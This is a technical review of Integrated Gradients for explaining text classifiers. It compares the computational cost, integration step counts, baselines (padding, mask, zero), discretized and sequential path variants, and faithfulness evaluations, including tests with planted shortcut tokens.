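These figures come from the paper's results table. The abstract gives lower ones, about 40 to 80 per cent for precision and 6 to 19 per cent for recall, without explaining the difference. In the table, BERT's precision falls by 72 percentage points when the answer no longer counts, so most of the overlap with the human rationales was the answer itself.

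One passage stated that Maria Skłodowska-Curie was the first female recipient of the Nobel Prize, and the question asked what she was the first female recipient of. All four models answered correctly. BERT's rationale was just "Nobel Prize", from which a reader cannot see how the model found the answer. DCN's rationale included "Maria" and "female", but also irrelevant words from "most famous people born".

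Ramnath and colleagues take the low recall as a sign that the models' reasoning is insufficient. But some of the low recall results from their procedure, which stops as soon as the answer changes. Once the answer span is removed, the procedure stops, so the words that led the model to that span are never added to the rationale. Comparison with a human rationale also measures plausibility, so a model that found the answer by a shortcut would have low recall even if the extracted rationale were perfectly faithful.

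It is also unclear what the scores were, because the formula printed in the paper leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the code left it out too, the experiment ranked words by the size of their average gradient, which measures sensitivity and doesn't satisfy completeness. Even if the code included the factor, the norm would have discarded the signs of the scores.

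## How many gradient steps a rationale costs

Ramnath and colleagues computed their scores with 50 steps, so explaining an answer took 50 forward and 50 backward passes, whereas producing the answer took one forward pass. Each step needs both passes because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023), in *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, estimate that Integrated Gradients usually takes 50 to 1,000 times as long as a single prediction.

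A backward pass does roughly twice the arithmetic of a forward pass because each layer needs one matrix multiplication for the gradient of its inputs and another for the gradient of its weights. One step of Integrated Gradients, which is a forward pass and a backward pass, therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, and 50 steps take about as much as 150. Deleting one token at a time takes n + 1 forward passes for n tokens, so it needs less computation than 50 steps for texts under roughly 150 tokens and more for longer ones. Deletion takes 17 passes for an average e-SNLI item of 16 tokens and 4,762 for an average Evidence Inference article of 4,761 tokens, where it needs about 32 times the computation of Integrated Gradients.

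Attribution doesn't need the gradients for the weights, and switching them off saves about half of the backward pass. Each step then takes about as much compute as two forward passes, which lowers the break-even point to about 100 tokens. Timings by Chan and colleagues fit this estimate. One step took about 2.2 times as long as running a learned extractor, which needs a single forward pass through a model of the same type.

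The advantage of gradients over ablation, which switches parts off, grows with the number of parts to score. The forum post *Interpretability* calls Integrated Gradients computationally efficient compared with ablation, both for inputs and for activations inside a network. A layer may have thousands of activations, and ablation needs a forward pass for each, while one backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. The advantage shrinks when there are several outputs to explain, because each word of a generated text needs its own backward passes.

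### Batching and memory

The steps don't depend on one another, so a developer can run them as a batch, as Sundararajan and colleagues noted in 2017. A short sentence leaves most of a graphics processor (GPU) idle. Stacking 50 scaled copies of the sentence keeps the GPU busy and lets it load each weight once for all the copies instead of 50 times. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, so once the GPU is busy, more steps take more time. Bhat and Raychowdhury found that the usual step counts for an image classifier are already past that point.

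Batching also takes memory, because the GPU has to hold every layer's intermediate values for every copy in the batch until the backward pass uses them. Deletion has no backward pass, so it can discard a layer's values once later layers have used them.

Long texts make the memory problem worse, because attention computes a weight for every pair of positions. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, so a text of 512 tokens needs 12 × 12 × 512 × 512, or about 38 million weights. At four bytes each, these take up 151 megabytes, and 50 copies take up about 7.5 gigabytes, before counting any other values. With 128 tokens, all 50 copies fit into about 0.5 gigabytes. Some software saves this memory by recomputing the attention weights during the backward pass. A developer can also split the 50 steps into five batches of ten and add up the gradients, which gives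 the same scores but may take longer.

Longer texts take more time because doubling the length doubles most of the arithmetic in each pass and quadruples the part that compares pairs of positions. Integrated Gradients needs the same number of passes if the step count stays fixed, but deletion needs twice as many.

### Fifty steps or a thousand

The 2017 paper recommended 20 to 1,000 steps, depending on the model. Captum, Meta's attribution library, defaulted to 50 when Chan and colleagues used it in 2022. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier text classification papers that used between 10 and 1,000 steps. Those papers set one number for the whole model rather than one for each text.

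Chan and colleagues measured the effect of the extra steps. They trained BigBird-Base, a transformer for long inputs, to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST dataset as positive or negative, then extracted rationales with nine different step counts. The faithfulness scores are averages over three training runs and the five rationale lengths used in ERASER. AUPRC measures agreement with human rationales on a scale to 100. The paper gives no unit for time, but the values could plausibly be seconds.

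| Steps | Convergence gap | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | AUPRC | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.07 | 0.119 | 0.258 | 49.9 | 0.0079 |
| 5 | 6.83 | 0.134 | 0.275 | 49.4 | 0.0115 |
| 10 | 6.55 | 0.222 | 0.210 | 55.9 | 0.0208 |
| 30 | 4.91 | 0.258 | 0.202 | 57.2 | 0.0580 |
| 50 | 2.89 | 0.265 | 0.199 | 57.7 | 0.0954 |
| 70 | 2.50 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 58.1 | 0.133 |
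| 100 | 2.01 | 0.271 | 0.197 | 58.3 | 0.189 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.276 | 0.195 | 58.6 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.278 | 0.195 | 58.6 | 1.88 |

Going from 3 to 50 steps raises comprehensiveness by 0.146. The next 950 steps add only 0.013, less than the 0.017 spread between results at either setting. Sufficiency and AUPRC level off at about the same point. Time rises in proportion to the number of steps, so 1,000 steps take about 20 times as long as 50. If the times are in seconds, the 1,821 sentences of the SST test set would take about 14 seconds with 3 steps, 3 minutes with 50 and 57 minutes with 1,000.

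With very few steps, Integrated Gradients can do worse than the plain gradient, which needs only one backward pass. On the same classifiers, the plain gradient scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness and 0.256 on sufficiency, slightly better than Integrated Gradients with three steps. Ten steps were enough for Integrated Gradients to overtake it on both measures. Chan and colleagues used three steps in their main comparisons, partly because some of the methods compute attributions throughout training, where 50 steps per example would have taken too much computation. The step count therefore partly explains the low scores for Integrated Gradients in those comparisons.

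The convergence gap is a poor guide to when a rationale is good enough. Comprehensiveness rises by two thirds between 5 and 10 steps, although the gap hardly changes. Increasing the steps from 50 to 1,000 cuts the gap by three quarters but has little effect on comprehensiveness. A rationale depends only on the order of the scores, which can stabilise before their sum does. A developer needs a small gap to report that one word accounts for 30 per cent of the output, but can tolerate a larger gap when selecting only the top five words.

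### Some texts need far more

Chan and colleagues reported averages, which can hide individual texts with large errors. Makino and colleagues measured each text separately, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on two collections of news texts and a version of SST. They drew 100 test items at random for each model-dataset pair. For each item, they divided the convergence gap by the change in output that the scores should add up to, and recorded the first step count at which this error fell within 5 per cent.

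For the large version of BERT on AG News, more than 60 of the 100 texts reached that level within 100 steps, and 98 within 1,000, so a fixed setting of 1,000 wastes most of its computation on most of the texts. But a few texts were still far off with many more steps, and some errors exceeded 700 per cent even at 5,000 steps. These percentages can overstate the problem, because even a modest gap becomes a large percentage when the change in output is small.

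Adding steps didn't always reduce the error either. For some texts, the error rose and fell sharply. This makes the figure of 98 less reliable, since a text's error may have been within 5 per cent at one step count and above it again at the next.

Makino and colleagues trace the errors to the gradient, which is close to zero along most of the path and very large over a few short stretches. Suppose the output rises by 1 in total, all within a stretch that covers 0.002 of the path, so its rate of increase there is 500. With 100 steps, the sample points are 0.01 apart. If they all miss the stretch, the scores add up to 0. If one lands in it, the sum applies the rate of 500 to a full interval and gives 500 × 0.01 = 5, five times the correct total. With 1,000 steps, about two points land in the stretch and the total is roughly right.

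The errors also affect the rationale. In the texts that Makino and colleagues inspected, the errors were concentrated on a few words, and some words received contributions that didn't appear in a more accurate calculation. An unlucky set of points can therefore rank the wrong word highest.

They advise choosing the number of steps for each text by starting with a power of 2 and increasing it until the error settles. They warn that the repeated attempts may increase the total computation. With the 2017 formula, however, the points for 128 steps are all among the points for 256, so doubling from 128 to 256 takes only 128 new gradients if the program has kept the earlier sum. The error can be small by chance, so it's safer to continue until the scores also agree between one doubling and the next.

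### Better use of each gradient

The simplest way to save steps is to take the gradient at the midpoint of each interval instead of at the far end, as the 2017 formula does. For "not good", a single gradient at the midpoint of the path gives the exact scores. For smooth gradients, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error when using the far end and quarters it when using the midpoint. Both methods compute one gradient per step.

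Gauss–Legendre integration sets both the positions of the points and their weights. With m points, it's exact for any gradient that is a polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 along the path. Suppose the gradient is 4α³, which averages exactly 1. Averaging two gradients gives 2.25 if they're taken at the far ends of two equal intervals, 0.875 at the midpoints, and exactly 1 at the Gauss–Legendre points (about 0.21 and 0.79).

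This advantage depends on smoothness, which text classifiers often lack. Makino and colleagues found that the ordinary Riemann sum was consistently more accurate than Gauss–Legendre integration on their models. They didn't test the midpoint rule.

For piecewise linear networks, one can compute the integral exactly with one gradient per linear piece, because the gradient is constant within each piece. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur published such a method in 2019, and Bhat and Raychowdhury report that it runs up to 1.7 times faster. But Swain and Singhi (2024) estimate in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* that it needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. It also can't handle a standard transformer, because attention and layer normalisation aren't piecewise linear.

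### Uneven spacing

Other researchers put more points where the gradient matters or changes quickly, but they measured the savings only on image classifiers. Bhat and Raychowdhury worked with InceptionV3, an ImageNet classifier. In one example, the probability of the class reached 0.83 only a quarter of the way along the path from the baseline to the full image, where it was 0.89. Equal spacing would use three quarters of the steps on the remaining 0.06.

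Bhat and Raychowdhury's algorithm first divides the path into a few equal intervals and runs a forward pass at each boundary. It then allocates the steps in proportion to the square root of the change in probability across each interval. Out of 90 steps, four intervals that account for 64, 16, 16 and 4 per cent of the change would get 40, 20, 20 and 10. Allocating in direct proportion would give the last interval only about four, and they found that this left too few steps for the flat parts of the path.

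The method ran 2.6 times faster than equal spacing for a convergence gap of 0.02, and 3.6 times faster for a gap of 0.005. The extra forward passes took 0.2 to 3.2 per cent of the total time. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse because some intervals again got too few steps.

This rule can fail on text because words can cancel each other out. In "not good", the output rises slightly from zero, then returns to zero at the midpoint of the path. With two intervals, the rule gives the first half no steps because the output is the same at both ends, even though "good" gains 0.25 there and "not" loses 0.25. Without that half, "good" scores −0.25 instead of 0 and "not" scores −0.75 instead of −1. The scores still add up to −1, so the convergence gap doesn't reveal the mistake. Four intervals would detect the rise and fall in this example, but a longer sentence could have a similar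 reversal within a shorter interval.

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, chooses the points once for each model. The error from each interval is at most about half the rate at which the gradient changes there, multiplied by the square of the interval's length, so intervals should be short where the gradient changes quickly. Swain and Singhi estimated these rates from 200 images with 128 points each, searched for the positions with the smallest upper bound on the total error, and used the same positions for about 40,000 images. The table gives the convergence gap for InceptionV3 as a share of the change in output.

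| Gradients per image | Integrated Gradients, equal spacing | Integrated Gradients, RiemannOpt | Blur Integrated Gradients, equal spacing | Blur Integrated Gradients, RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 |

Swain and Singhi claim up to a fourfold reduction in gradient steps. That figure holds for Blur Integrated Gradients, a variant that starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, where 16 chosen points match 64 evenly spaced ones. For ordinary Integrated Gradients, 16 chosen points don't quite match 32 evenly spaced ones, and the advantage disappears at 128 points. Its smallest error is also still above the 5 per cent that the 2017 paper recommends.

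One set of positions works for so many images because InceptionV3 begins to recognise most of them at about the same brightness, roughly a tenth of the way along the path. Makino and colleagues found that the stretches with large gradients were in very different places for different texts, so a schedule that suits one sentence may miss the important part of the path for another. Bhat and Raychowdhury's method looks more promising for text because it examines each input separately.

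### Leaving out the flat stretch

If the output hardly changes over most of the path, skipping that part might save gradient steps. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, tested this idea on 2,500 ImageNet photographs and three image classifiers. They split the path where the output had made 90 per cent of its total change, and computed separate scores for each part.

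Faithfulness was measured by removing pixels in order of their scores, once starting with the highest and once starting with the lowest. A more faithful ranking gives a larger area between the two curves of model output.

| Classifier | Share of path before the split | Size of scores after the split, relative to before | Faithfulness, before the split | Faithfulness, after the split | Faithfulness, whole path |
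|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.54 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.82 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.82 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

The part of the path after the split produces only a tenth of the change in output, but the total absolute value of its scores is about two to two and a half times that of the first part. Completeness doesn't keep these scores small, because large positive and negative scores cancel in the sum. The scores from after the split also make the result less faithful. For all three classifiers, the first part alone gave a better ranking than the whole path, and its scores changed less when the researchers added a little noise to the image.

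Miglani and colleagues wanted better attributions and reported no time savings, but using only the first part of the path could save considerable time. They used 200 steps for the whole path, and at the same spacing the first 28 per cent would take 56. Finding where to split the path needs only forward passes. However, the scores would then add up to 90 per cent of the change in output instead of all of it.

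The flat stretch may not be as dispensable in text as it is in images. The later part of the path for a photograph mostly brightens an object that is already recognisable. But the output for a sentence could be flat because the effects of two words, such as "not" and "good", cancel out, and a rationale that leaves out their contributions may miss the negation.

The choice of output also affects how much the flat stretch matters. Miglani and colleagues explained the raw score for a class. Explaining the probability instead lets the softmax shrink the gradients wherever the classifier is nearly certain. In a two-class model, this shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of words at any single point, but it varies along the path, so some steps count more than others and the final ranking can change. Miglani and colleagues therefore advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path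 before trusting the total.

*MFABA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) saves steps by abandoning the straight line between baseline and input. It moves the input in the direction that most increases the model's error until the predicted class changes. For each feature, it multiplies the movement between successive points by the average gradient and adds up the results. This usually takes 3 to 10 forward and backward passes, compared with the 30 to 200 that the paper gives for Integrated Gradients. But the two methods don't compute the same rationale, because MFABA's scores describe what would push the input into another class, whereas Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline.

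## Integration paths designed for words

Better spacing makes the integral more accurate but doesn't change the straight-line path. The vector halfway between the zero vector and the embedding of "good" belongs to no word, whereas a photograph dimmed to half its brightness is still a photograph. A classifier only receives embeddings from its lookup table, so training never directly shaped its response to the vectors in between. With a zero baseline and 50 steps, 49 of the 50 gradients come from such points.

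Completeness constrains only the total attribution, so swings in the output between baseline and input can still change how that total is divided among the words. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) attributes poor results with a zero baseline in large language models to this part of the path. To address the problem in text classifiers, researchers have tried a better baseline and a different path.

### What an absent word looks like

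Each baseline assumes something about what a missing word means. The zero vector treats a missing word as an extremely unimportant one. In one example from *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), Integrated Gradients showed no discernible pattern, and the paper suggested that a zero baseline doesn't suit word embeddings.

The padding token extends short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Models normally ignore padded positions, so using this token as the baseline treats an absent word as an unused position. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding vector is untrained and could happen to lie close to some words and far from others.

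During pre-training, BERT learned to guess words hidden by the mask token, so the token stands for a word that is present but unknown. Enguehard prefers it because training should have made it about equally close to every word. But BERT's pre-training hid only about 15 per cent of tokens, so a sentence made entirely of masks is also unlike the text it was trained on. A fourth option is the mean of all the embeddings, which stands for an average word.

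The advice from 2017 was to choose a baseline whose output is near zero. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, found that masks met this condition better than padding. At 25 tokens, the model's output was 0.05 for masks and 0.80 for padding, but at one token it was 1.36 for masks and 1.40 for padding. However, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, found that zero vectors gave outputs closer to zero than masks did at every text length, using a RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is.

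A near-zero output isn't enough to make an input a suitable baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that one could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. If the altered photograph were the baseline, the attributions could contain artefacts of the alteration.

### Moving through neighbouring words

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a route that stays closer to real words. Their algorithm works backwards from each input word to the baseline, which is the padding token:

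1. Before any attribution, find the nearest neighbours of every word in the vocabulary and store them. The main experiments appear to use 500 neighbours per word.
2. Choose one neighbour of the current word as the anchor.
3. Check each dimension of the anchor. If its value lies between the input's and the baseline's, keep it. Otherwise, replace it with a value one step from the input towards the baseline.
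4. Use the adjusted vector as the next point on the path, and search next among the anchor's own neighbours.
5. After m points, multiply the gradient at each point by the movement to the next point, and add up the products.

Step 3 keeps the path monotonic, so no dimension reverses direction. In an invented example with m = 4, "wonderful" has the embedding (2, −1), the baseline is (0, 0), and one neighbour, "lovely", is at (1.2, −1.2). The neighbour's first value lies between 0 and 2, so it stays. Its second lies outside the range from −1 to 0, so −0.75 replaces it, and the next point is (1.2, −0.75).

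There are two rules for choosing the anchor, Greedy and MaxCount. Greedy picks the neighbour that the adjustment moves least. If "great" is at (2.3, −0.8), the adjustment moves it 0.8, to (1.5, −0.8). It moves "lovely" only 0.45, so Greedy picks "lovely". MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range, and these two words would tie with one each.

The adjusted point is no longer the embedding of "lovely", so the path runs near words but not through them. Sanyal and Ren measured the average distance from each point to the nearest word. The table gives this distance and two faithfulness scores for the Greedy version on the 1,821 test sentences of SST2, the two-class version of SST. Both scores use a single cutoff, the top 20 per cent of words. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

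| Model and method | Distance to nearest word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.344 | 0.248 | 0.275 |
| DistilBERT, Discretized | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.237 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.302 | 0.237 | 0.396 |
| BERT, Discretized | 0.249 | 0.292 | 0.374 |
| RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients | 0.669 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
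| RoBERTa, Discretized | 0.460 | 0.218 | 0.215 |

Sanyal and Ren also tested the same three models on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, and report that their method won in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where the distance fell by about a third but comprehensiveness also fell, from 0.226 to 0.198. Some of the wins are less clear. For BERT on SST2, for example, Input × Gradient had a sufficiency of 0.366, better than either path method.

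Sanyal and Ren's control experiment weakens the case for the neighbour search. They measured log-odds, the average change in the log-probability of the predicted class when padding replaces the top 20 per cent of words. More negative values are better. For DistilBERT on IMDB, Integrated Gradients scored −0.446 and the best discretized version scored −0.878. Picking each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary achieved about nine tenths of that improvement, with a score of −0.834. They also found only a weak correlation, 0.32 on average, between log-odds and distance to the nearest word, and even that figure is unreliable because they computed it from three methods per combination.

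When the path runs through words, adding steps widens the convergence gap, because each new step extends the path to another word instead of dividing the existing path more finely. Increasing the number of points from 10 to 300 raised the gap from 2.3 to 11.0 per cent, while for Integrated Gradients it fell from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent. Sanyal and Ren reduce the gap by inserting midpoints between successive points. Three rounds of insertion cut it from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent but made log-odds slightly worse.

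Like Integrated Gradients, the method needs one gradient per point, but it also needs a search. With seven words, 30 points and 500 neighbours, the search makes 105,000 comparisons. A program can process the words and neighbours in parallel but not the points, because each search starts from the previous anchor.

### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard pointed out that Integrated Gradients and its discretized version move every word at once, so the intermediate points may form a sentence with a different meaning, even if they are all real words. For example, "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and often have similar embeddings, so a path from "good" could pass close to "bad". The gradient would then be computed for the wrong sentence, even though the model would have seen both words in training.

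Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word and keeps the rest of the sentence intact:

1. Replace the first word with the mask token.
2. Move in a straight line from the mask's embedding back to the word's, computing the gradient at each step.
3. Average the gradients, multiply them by the distance moved in each dimension, and add up the products.
4. Repeat for every other word, then divide all the scores by their norm.

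Completeness now applies to each word separately, so before normalisation a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. This is the deletion score described at the start, with a mask as the replacement. The gradients along the path affect only the accuracy of the approximation, and dividing every score by the same norm doesn't change their order. With exact integration, Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore ranks words in the same order as deletion.

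For "not good", the scores before division are the deletion scores, −2 and −1, which don't add up to the change in output. Like deletion, the method also handles repeated words poorly, a weakness Integrated Gradients was designed to avoid.

The equivalence makes the computation hard to justify. Enguehard's SST2 sentences average about 25 words, so 50 steps per word take 1,250 forward and backward passes, while deletion takes 26 forward passes. On one Nvidia T4 GPU, Sequential Integrated Gradients took about an hour per model on SST2. With BERT, 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days, or roughly three and a half minutes each. Enguehard suggests ten steps per word, which gave a comprehensiveness of 0.373 for BERT on SST2, compared with 0.392 for 50 steps. Integrated Gradients scored 0.352 with 250 steps, about as much computation as ten steps per word. The comparison doesn't include deletion.

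### Nearest words along the line

Sinha Roy and Kundu returned to moving all words together. Their complaint about Sanyal and Ren's algorithm is that it starts each search from the last anchor, so the path can wander away from both ends and leave uneven gaps. Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients works as follows:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the straight line between the mask token and the input word.
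2. Around each point, find the nearest words in the vocabulary.
3. Choose one as the anchor with the Greedy or MaxCount rule, and adjust its dimensions as before.
4. Insert a midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points, then add up the gradients multiplied by the movements.

Stored neighbour lists can't be used for step 2, because the points on the line aren't words. With 30 points per word, a seven-word sentence needs 210 searches of the vocabulary, which has about 30,000 tokens in BERT. On Rotten Tomatoes, with 30 steps each, the discretized method took twice as long as Integrated Gradients, and the uniform version took six times as long.

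The researchers used BERT and DistilBERT on the same three sentiment datasets, and BERT on 950 SQuAD questions. On SST2, comprehensiveness for DistilBERT was 0.248 with Integrated Gradients, 0.301 with the earlier discretized method and 0.389 with the uniform one. For BERT, the scores were 0.237, 0.293 and 0.293. On SQuAD, where they masked half the tokens, comprehensiveness for the start of the answer rose only from 0.732 to 0.742. On Rotten Tomatoes, BERT's sufficiency was slightly worse than with Integrated Gradients (0.409 against 0.401).

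The uniform path reduced the convergence gap but left it large. For DistilBERT on SST2, the median gap was 25 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the earlier method. Sanyal and Ren had reported an average of 4.9 per cent for the same model and dataset, and the 2024 paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Path or baseline?

Sinha Roy and Kundu changed the path and the baseline together. Their SST2 scores for Integrated Gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with a padding baseline, but their own method uses a mask baseline. Enguehard's experiments separate the two changes because they cover both baselines for all three models and all three sentiment datasets. These are the averages over the nine combinations, calculated from the paper's tables.

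| Method | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, mask | Sufficiency, padding | Sufficiency, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.194 | 0.386 | 0.278 | 0.205 |
| Discretized | 0.245 | 0.269 | 0.254 | 0.238 |
| Sequential | 0.393 | 0.413 | 0.181 | 0.165 |

Switching the baseline to masks doubles the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients without adding computation. It also removes the advantage of the discretized path. With masks, the straight line had higher comprehensiveness than that path in all nine combinations and better sufficiency in eight. Sequential Integrated Gradients does well with either baseline, but with masks its average lead in comprehensiveness was only 0.027, and it did worse than the straight line in two combinations.

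The uniform method's lead probably comes from its baseline as well. On SST2, Enguehard reports 0.445 for DistilBERT and 0.345 for BERT using Integrated Gradients with masks, both higher than the uniform method's 0.389 and 0.293. The two papers' padding results differ by at most 0.003 on these models, so their numbers should be roughly comparable.

Enguehard took the success of the sequential method as a sign that interpolated sentences should keep the original meaning. But when a single word moves, its exact score depends only on the sentences at the two ends of the path, so the method's success can't show that points near real words give better gradients. The equivalence with deletion suggests instead that the method works because a sentence with one masked word is close to what BERT saw in pre-training.

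### Which axioms survive

The two discretized methods are still path methods, so with exact integration they satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance, and give a score of zero to any feature that the function ignores. Sanyal and Ren required monotonic paths so that they could approximate the integral with a sum, but Enguehard notes that a more general integral allows a path to turn back. Attributions along such a path still satisfy completeness but may violate non-decreasing positivity.

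Both methods lose the properties that singled out the straight line. Symmetry fails because the route depends on which words are nearby, so two interchangeable dimensions with equal values can follow different routes. Affine scale invariance also fails, because multiplying one dimension by ten changes the distances between words and therefore the neighbours.

Sequential Integrated Gradients keeps implementation invariance but loses completeness for the whole sentence. Enguehard says that symmetry also fails in general, but the example in the paper doesn't establish this. The example uses two identical words in a model that treats both positions alike, so masking either word has the same effect and both get the same score. Symmetry can still fail between single dimensions of different words, because each dimension changes along the path together with the other dimensions of its own word.

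### The replacement token in the evaluation

A test can favour a baseline if it replaces removed words with the same token the baseline uses. Sanyal and Ren's log-odds score replaces words with padding, and their attributions also start from padding. Enguehard's log-odds scores seem to have the same problem. Input × Gradient has no baseline, so its results should be the same in Enguehard's tables for the padding and mask baselines. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely change, but its log-odds for BERT on SST2 moves from −0.454 to −0.263. Enguehard most likely changed the replacement token along with the baseline.

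Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are safer in this respect because Sanyal and Ren's definition deletes words outright. The gain from masks in the table above is therefore unlikely to come from a shared token. However, comprehensiveness is biased towards the sequential method, since both measure the effect of removing words from an otherwise intact sentence.

The choice of replacement can change which algorithm ranks highest. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that rankings were consistent when different models rewrote the text naturally, but differed significantly when words were erased, masked or blanked out in other ways. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026), a study of models that turn text and images into search vectors, still uses padding both as the baseline, with 16 integration steps, and as the replacement when it checks the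 top-scoring tokens.

### Independent results and trained masks

Aghababaei and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and its sequential version on tweets, film reviews and accounts of verbal aggression. They used 300 steps for Integrated Gradients and deleted words in order of absolute score. The four baselines gave similar faithfulness, but masks were consistently the worst by a small, statistically significant margin, even though they had the smallest convergence gap. Enguehard's preference for masks therefore doesn't hold for every model, and developers have to compare baselines on their own classifier.

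The sequential method improved on Integrated Gradients only in comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. It took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for Integrated Gradients. On the three datasets with longer texts, the researchers limited it to 50 steps per word to reduce the running time, so the comparison isn't quite equal. They left out the discretized method because it required too much computation and gave inconsistent results on RoBERTa.

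Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masked tokens, so they are trained on inputs that contain masks. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a mask is a natural baseline for their model, Steerling-8B, because it was trained on texts with widely varying proportions of masked tokens. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients inside such models, along a straight line from a layer's activations without the prompt to its activations with it. Training on masks teaches a model to handle them as input, but a model trained only on masks and words has not learned how to respond to the points between them.

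## Tests against planted shortcuts and retrained models

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how a classifier trained on complete sentences responds to text with words missing. When removing "wonderful ending" from the invented review lowers the probability of "positive", part of the drop may come from losing the praise and part from the sentence breaking off in the middle.

Bastings and Filippova describe this as a known problem with deletion, both for attribution and for checking other algorithms. Comparing the fall with the effect of deleting random words helps only in part, because some deletions damage a sentence more than others. For example, deleting "film" from "a slow film with a wonderful ending" does more damage than deleting the second "a", which leaves nearly normal English.

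Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stayed confident when given only a few words of a text, even when those words made no sense to people. A good sufficiency score therefore doesn't prove that the words in the rationale produced the original prediction.

In their 2026 paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues turn the objection into two conditions for a faithful attribution. The scores must predict what happens when the input changes (agreement), and the model's training must have covered that kind of change (validity). Deletion fails the validity condition for an ordinary classifier, and they argue that gradients fail the agreement condition because a gradient describes tiny changes, while people usually want to know the effect of removing a word. The paper argues for the developers' own way of training generative models and doesn't test these claims on classifiers.

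Researchers have tried two main remedies in experiments on classifiers. Some plant a rule in the training data so that they know in advance which tokens matter. Others train the classifier on texts with gaps so that such texts are no longer outside its training distribution.

### Planting a rule

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) wanted to help developers find shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but may fail elsewhere. In one example sentence given to a BERT sentiment classifier, the gradient norm scored "eastwood" highest of all the words, Input × Gradient and LIME scored it lowest, and Integrated Gradients scored it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier linked certain names with a label could not tell from these results whether it did.

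Their test works as follows:

1. Choose a rule and invent tokens for it that don't occur in the dataset.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels according to the rule. Adding these copies makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another of the same type on the original.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the planted tokens.
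5. Rank the tokens with each attribution algorithm and check whether the planted ones come first.

Step 4 verifies that the model uses the rule. The BERT models trained on the enlarged data labelled at least 99.7 per cent of these texts correctly, and the LSTMs (recurrent networks) at least 99.8 per cent. The models trained on the original data scored at chance, 50 per cent, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the models had also learned the normal task.

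The researchers used three rules to plant shortcuts. In the single-token rule, "#0" or "#1" gives the label. In the token-in-context rule, "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a third special token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both "#0" and "#1" appear, and the first one gives the label. Real shortcuts can also involve several words. For instance, IMDB classifiers learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone means little. For the two-token rules, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone wouldn't be informative.

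Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The table shows the paper's results averaged over SST2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Integrated Gradients here explains the raw class score and uses 100 steps. Its second baseline is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

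| Algorithm | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown word | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
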